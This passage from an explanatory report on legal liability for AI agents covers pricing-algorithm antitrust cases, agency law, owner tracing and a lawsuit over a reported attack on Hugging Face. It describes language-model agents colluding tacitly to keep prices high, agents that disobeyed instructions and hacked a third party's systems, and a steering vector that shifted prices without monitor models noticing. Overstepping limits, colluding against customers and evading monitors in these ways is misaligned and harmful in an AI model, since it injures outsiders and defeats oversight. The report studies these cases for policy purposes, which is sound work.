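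| Agents coordinate without messages | Probably legal | Probably legal |

Language models have kept prices high in many experiments without instructions to collude, so Schwartz is too cautious in writing that pricing algorithms do not yet seem capable of the Digital Eye scenario. Some of the models kept prices high out of habit rather than calculation, but the law would probably treat both kinds of behavior alike.

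### RealPage and shared pricing software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data about their leases and that its software used the data to push rents up. They later added several large landlords to the case.

The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025, subject to a court's approval. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when its software recommends a rent, and to train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate class action by renters, more than two dozen landlords had agreed by October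 2025 to pay over $141 million.

The government's case against RealPage ended in a settlement, so it produced no ruling on when sharing software counts as an agreement. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* against guests who had sued hotels in Las Vegas. The hotels had each licensed the same pricing software, but the court found that the licences did not restrain trade. The claim on appeal did not depend on the hotels pooling confidential data. In a case about health insurers that March, the Justice Department had argued for a broader rule, under which competitors can break the law by jointly using an algorithm even if each remains free to reject its recommendations.

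In 2016, the EU's highest court ruled on a case about Eturas, a Lithuanian booking platform shared by travel agencies. The platform's administrator sent agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts, and the software then applied the cap. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it.

Two shops that rent the same language model are less able to collude knowingly than the Lithuanian agencies were. They may not know that they use the same model, and neither sends the other confidential data. If copies of the model still set similar high prices, the reasoning in *Gibson* gives customers little basis for a legal claim.

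### State laws on pricing algorithms

California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy. The term covers any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law also bans users and distributors of such an algorithm from coercing others to adopt its prices. It makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

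AB 325's definition of a "common pricing algorithm" might cover a language model that reads competitors' public prices for two different shops. But using such an algorithm is illegal only if there is also a conspiracy or coercion, so the law does not prohibit most tacit collusion.

New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It targets software that collects rent data or similar information from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends what to charge. A landlord that knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations can break the law without speaking to another landlord. The law therefore comes much closer to banning the outcome itself. In November 2025, RealPage sued to block it, arguing that it restricts lawful speech.

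A landlord's own agent that browses public listings does something similar to the software described in New York's law, but for one client. Whether the law applies to it may depend on whether a court considers this coordination between landlords or ordinary market research.

### A duty not to be gullible

Schwartz adds a fifth scenario, the Gullible Agent, for simple programs that copy competitors' prices. An online seller can usually set one up by choosing which competitor to follow, how far above or below that competitor to price, and a minimum and maximum price. Such a program cannot detect that it is colluding, so it does not cheat on the collusion.

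Suppose one of the two coffee shops in the logit game always copies the other's price. The other shop then sets the price for both, and its most profitable choice is the monopoly price of about £1.92. It gains nothing by undercutting the copier, because the copier immediately matches the cut. Each round, 1,000 customers lose a total of £388 compared with competition, even though the two shops never agreed on anything.

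The FTC alleges that Amazon exploited this behaviour with an internal tool called Project Nessie, which predicted which competitors would follow a price increase, raised prices where they were likely to, and earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. The FTC brought this claim under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which covers unfair methods of competition, rather than under the Sherman Act. In September 2024 a judge refused to dismiss it. Amazon is the only firm alleged to have intended higher prices in this case, but Schwartz points out that sufficiently gullible programs could keep prices high without any firm intending it.

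He therefore proposes that anyone who uses a pricing algorithm should have a duty of care to make sure it is not unreasonably gullible. In the coffee example, capping the copying program's price at 1.60 would lead the other shop to charge 1.60 as well, and would cut the customers' loss from £388 to about £118. The copying shop has no reason to set that cap voluntarily, because its profit would fall too.

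One objection is that copying also spreads discounts. Schwartz rejects a wider use of antitrust law partly because it could threaten useful business conduct, and a badly drawn duty of care could do the same. Small sellers may also be unable to tell whether a program is gullible, particularly if they don't know the competitive price. Part of the duty might be better placed on the companies that supply the programs, since they could test them once for thousands of sellers.

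Copying can also produce prices that help nobody. Schwartz mentions two booksellers whose programs raised the price of a book about flies to $24 million on Amazon. One program charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first's, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. A court would have to decide whether a duty meant to protect customers from overcharging applies when nobody buys.

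### Certification before use

Riemer, Tosato and colleagues argue that a model should be tested and certified for good behaviour before anyone uses it to make market decisions such as setting prices or output. They make this argument in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

The evidence for this comes from experiments with reasoning agents, such as those built on DeepSeek-R1. Agents told simply to maximise profit colluded tacitly to a substantial degree. Instructions against collusion either made little difference or led to even higher prices, close to the monopoly level. The researchers could also shift prices with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Seven language models that read the agents' reasoning could not detect the change (correlation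 0.025, p = 0.867).

The evidence is too weak to support Riemer and colleagues' conclusion that certification is the only remaining solution. If they used an ordinary correlation test, those two figures imply fewer than 50 data points, so the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.3. In Garra's experiment with another DeepSeek model, a warning about a regulator removed more than half of the excess price. Limits on data, such as those in the RealPage settlement, also do not require reading a model's reasoning.

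The test would be difficult to design, as Riemer and colleagues acknowledge. In Lee's markets, two Gemini and two Claude sellers together colluded more than four Gemini sellers or four Claude sellers, so testing each model against copies of itself would have understated the risk. The four GPT sellers would also have qualified for a certificate based on the collusion index, despite their very high prices. Even a good test would cover only the instructions and price history used in it, and companies would have to repeat it with every new model.

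But one advantage of a certificate over a lawsuit is that nobody would have to prove an agreement. The same researchers suggest that steering certified models towards competition could leave customers better off than they are now, because tacit collusion is already widespread among people.

### What agency law offers outsiders

Outside markets, the question is often whether an agent's owner has to pay for what the agent did, which agency law answers for human agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the standard American definition of agency, in which a principal agrees that another person may act on its behalf and under its control.

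The law protects third parties in several ways. If an agent appears to have authority to sign a contract, the principal usually has to honour the contract, even if the principal had privately forbidden the deal. An employer has to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if it supervised them carefully.

Software does not fit this definition, because a legal agent has to be a person. American law generally treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it. The difference between an agent and a tool may not matter much for promises to customers. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

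For accidental harm, the difference between an employee and a tool can decide the case. Someone injured by a delivery driver's carelessness does not have to show that the driver's employer was careless too, but someone harmed by a tool usually has to prove that its owner chose, configured or supervised it carelessly. An agent's owner could therefore avoid paying for harm that an employer would have to pay for.

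Treating agents as employees would also leave some questions of liability open, because employers are generally not liable when employees pursue purely private aims. The agents in the July incident disobeyed their instructions, but they did so to pass a test that OpenAI had given them, and a court could reasonably see their conduct as part of the job.

Desai and Riedl advise against applying agency law directly to software. They would use it as a list of problems for engineers to solve, for example by controlling what an agent can do through the interfaces it uses. They also want developers to train agents to be loyal to their users and avoid conflicts of interest. Such loyalty could help a principal whose agents secretly help each other, but it does little for third parties, because a perfectly loyal pricing agent might serve its user by joining a cartel.

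A stricter alternative is to make whoever deploys an agent pay for any harm it does, even if they were not at fault. Victims would not have to investigate a company's precautions, and the company would have a reason to take them. Blycha and colleagues call such strict liability an open question and warn that it could discourage firms from using agents unless they can manage and insure the risk. They propose registering every agent to a legally responsible person. However, they are promoting their own design for such a system, and registration would work only if other services turned away unregistered agents.

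In negligence cases, a defendant is usually liable only if it could have foreseen the kind of harm, but it need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. A company that knows agents sometimes exceed their instructions therefore can't excuse itself by saying that nobody could have predicted what this particular agent did.

The EU has a form of strict liability for defective products, and a new directive extends it explicitly to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, and only for harms such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so the directive would not compensate a company like Hugging Face or a customer who paid too much.

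### Finding the owner

A victim can't sue an agent's owner without knowing who the owner is. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence is split between the victim and the company that hosts the model. The victim sees what the agent did, but not which model it used or whose account paid for it. The company has records linked to accounts, but doesn't know which session caused the harm.

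OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source of the July attack five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Chocron and colleagues say the link became clear only when the two companies' investigations connected.

One proposal aims to quickly link evidence about an agent to the account running it. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it, then asks the model's host to search its records for that text within a short period. If the text appears, the host can identify the account and warn its owner, stop the agent or respond to a court order.

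In tests with ordinary agents whose owners were not trying to hide, the method identified the right session almost every time. It works only if hosts keep records and cooperate, and if someone catches the agent while it is still reading new material. It can't trace agents that run on their owners' machines. When agents from several owners work together, tracing one does not reveal the rest.

Even a victim who knows who owns the agent may have nowhere to complain. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of agents' activity, but only one clearly showed a way to contest an agent's action. Some systems may have complaint procedures that their documents do not mention, but these would be of little use to outsiders who don't know about them.

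### One harm, several owners

When one company runs all the agents, a court does not have to divide responsibility for the harm among them. OpenAI would be responsible for all 700 agents that joined the July attack. The division matters when the agents have different owners.

Suppose agents from three firms together do £90,000 of damage. One firm goes bankrupt, and nobody can trace another firm's agent. Many legal systems can make each wrongdoer liable for all of a harm that can't be divided. If they do so here, the victim can collect the full £90,000 from the remaining firm. If each firm owes only a third, the victim gets £30,000. Full liability protects the victim but may be hard on a firm whose agent played a small part.

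Courts have also helped victims who could not prove which defendant hurt them. In a California case from 1948, two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man and one shot hit his eye. The court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired that shot. This approach is harder to apply to agents' owners because both hunters were careless, while an owner may have taken reasonable precautions.

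A person who knowingly helps someone else do wrong can share the liability. Agents sometimes write that they know an action is forbidden, as many did in July, but it is unclear whether a court should treat this as their owners' knowledge. If the owners all rented the same model, the victim may prefer to sue its developer. The developer could reply that each owner chose their agent's instructions, tools and level of supervision.

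### The case over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

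Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also points to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The first argument may not help much in court, because American judges have long held that a whole industry can be careless, and a known problem is easier to foresee.

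The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that many people share. An attack on one company does not obviously interfere with such rights, which may be why the complaint stresses the danger to anything connected to the internet. Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. California's courts used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to the marketing of opioids.

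Bonta wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The penalties for both defendants would total $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, or $3.5 million if each of the 700 agents did. The total could be much higher if the court counted every person OpenAI allegedly misled.

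The victims might receive little of this. Bonta also seeks restitution, which Xinhua describes as the return of improperly obtained money or property. OpenAI never received the money Hugging Face spent on its investigation, so restitution probably would not cover it. The complaint does argue that outsiders should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments, and an order to make testing safer would reduce that cost in future.

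Hugging Face would face other obstacles if it sued for its own losses. The main federal hacking law mostly requires intentional access, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in July that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record. The law also rules out civil claims for negligently designed software. An ordinary negligence claim may fail if the losses are purely financial. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income because of a nearby gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face could argue that its rebuilt machines count as damaged property.

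### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but experts say that existing US law may not cover rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). If they are right, the policy needs new legislation to work.

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). In the House, Democrat Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026,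 *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November 2026, is broader. It would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

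The word "unintended" would remove the main difficulty with the hacking law, because a victim like Hugging Face would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a price cartel, where a shop profits from the collusion but another company developed the model. If only the developer had to pay, the shop would have little reason to stop its agent.

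As of 4 December 2026, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, so victims of this year's incidents will probably have to rely on existing law.
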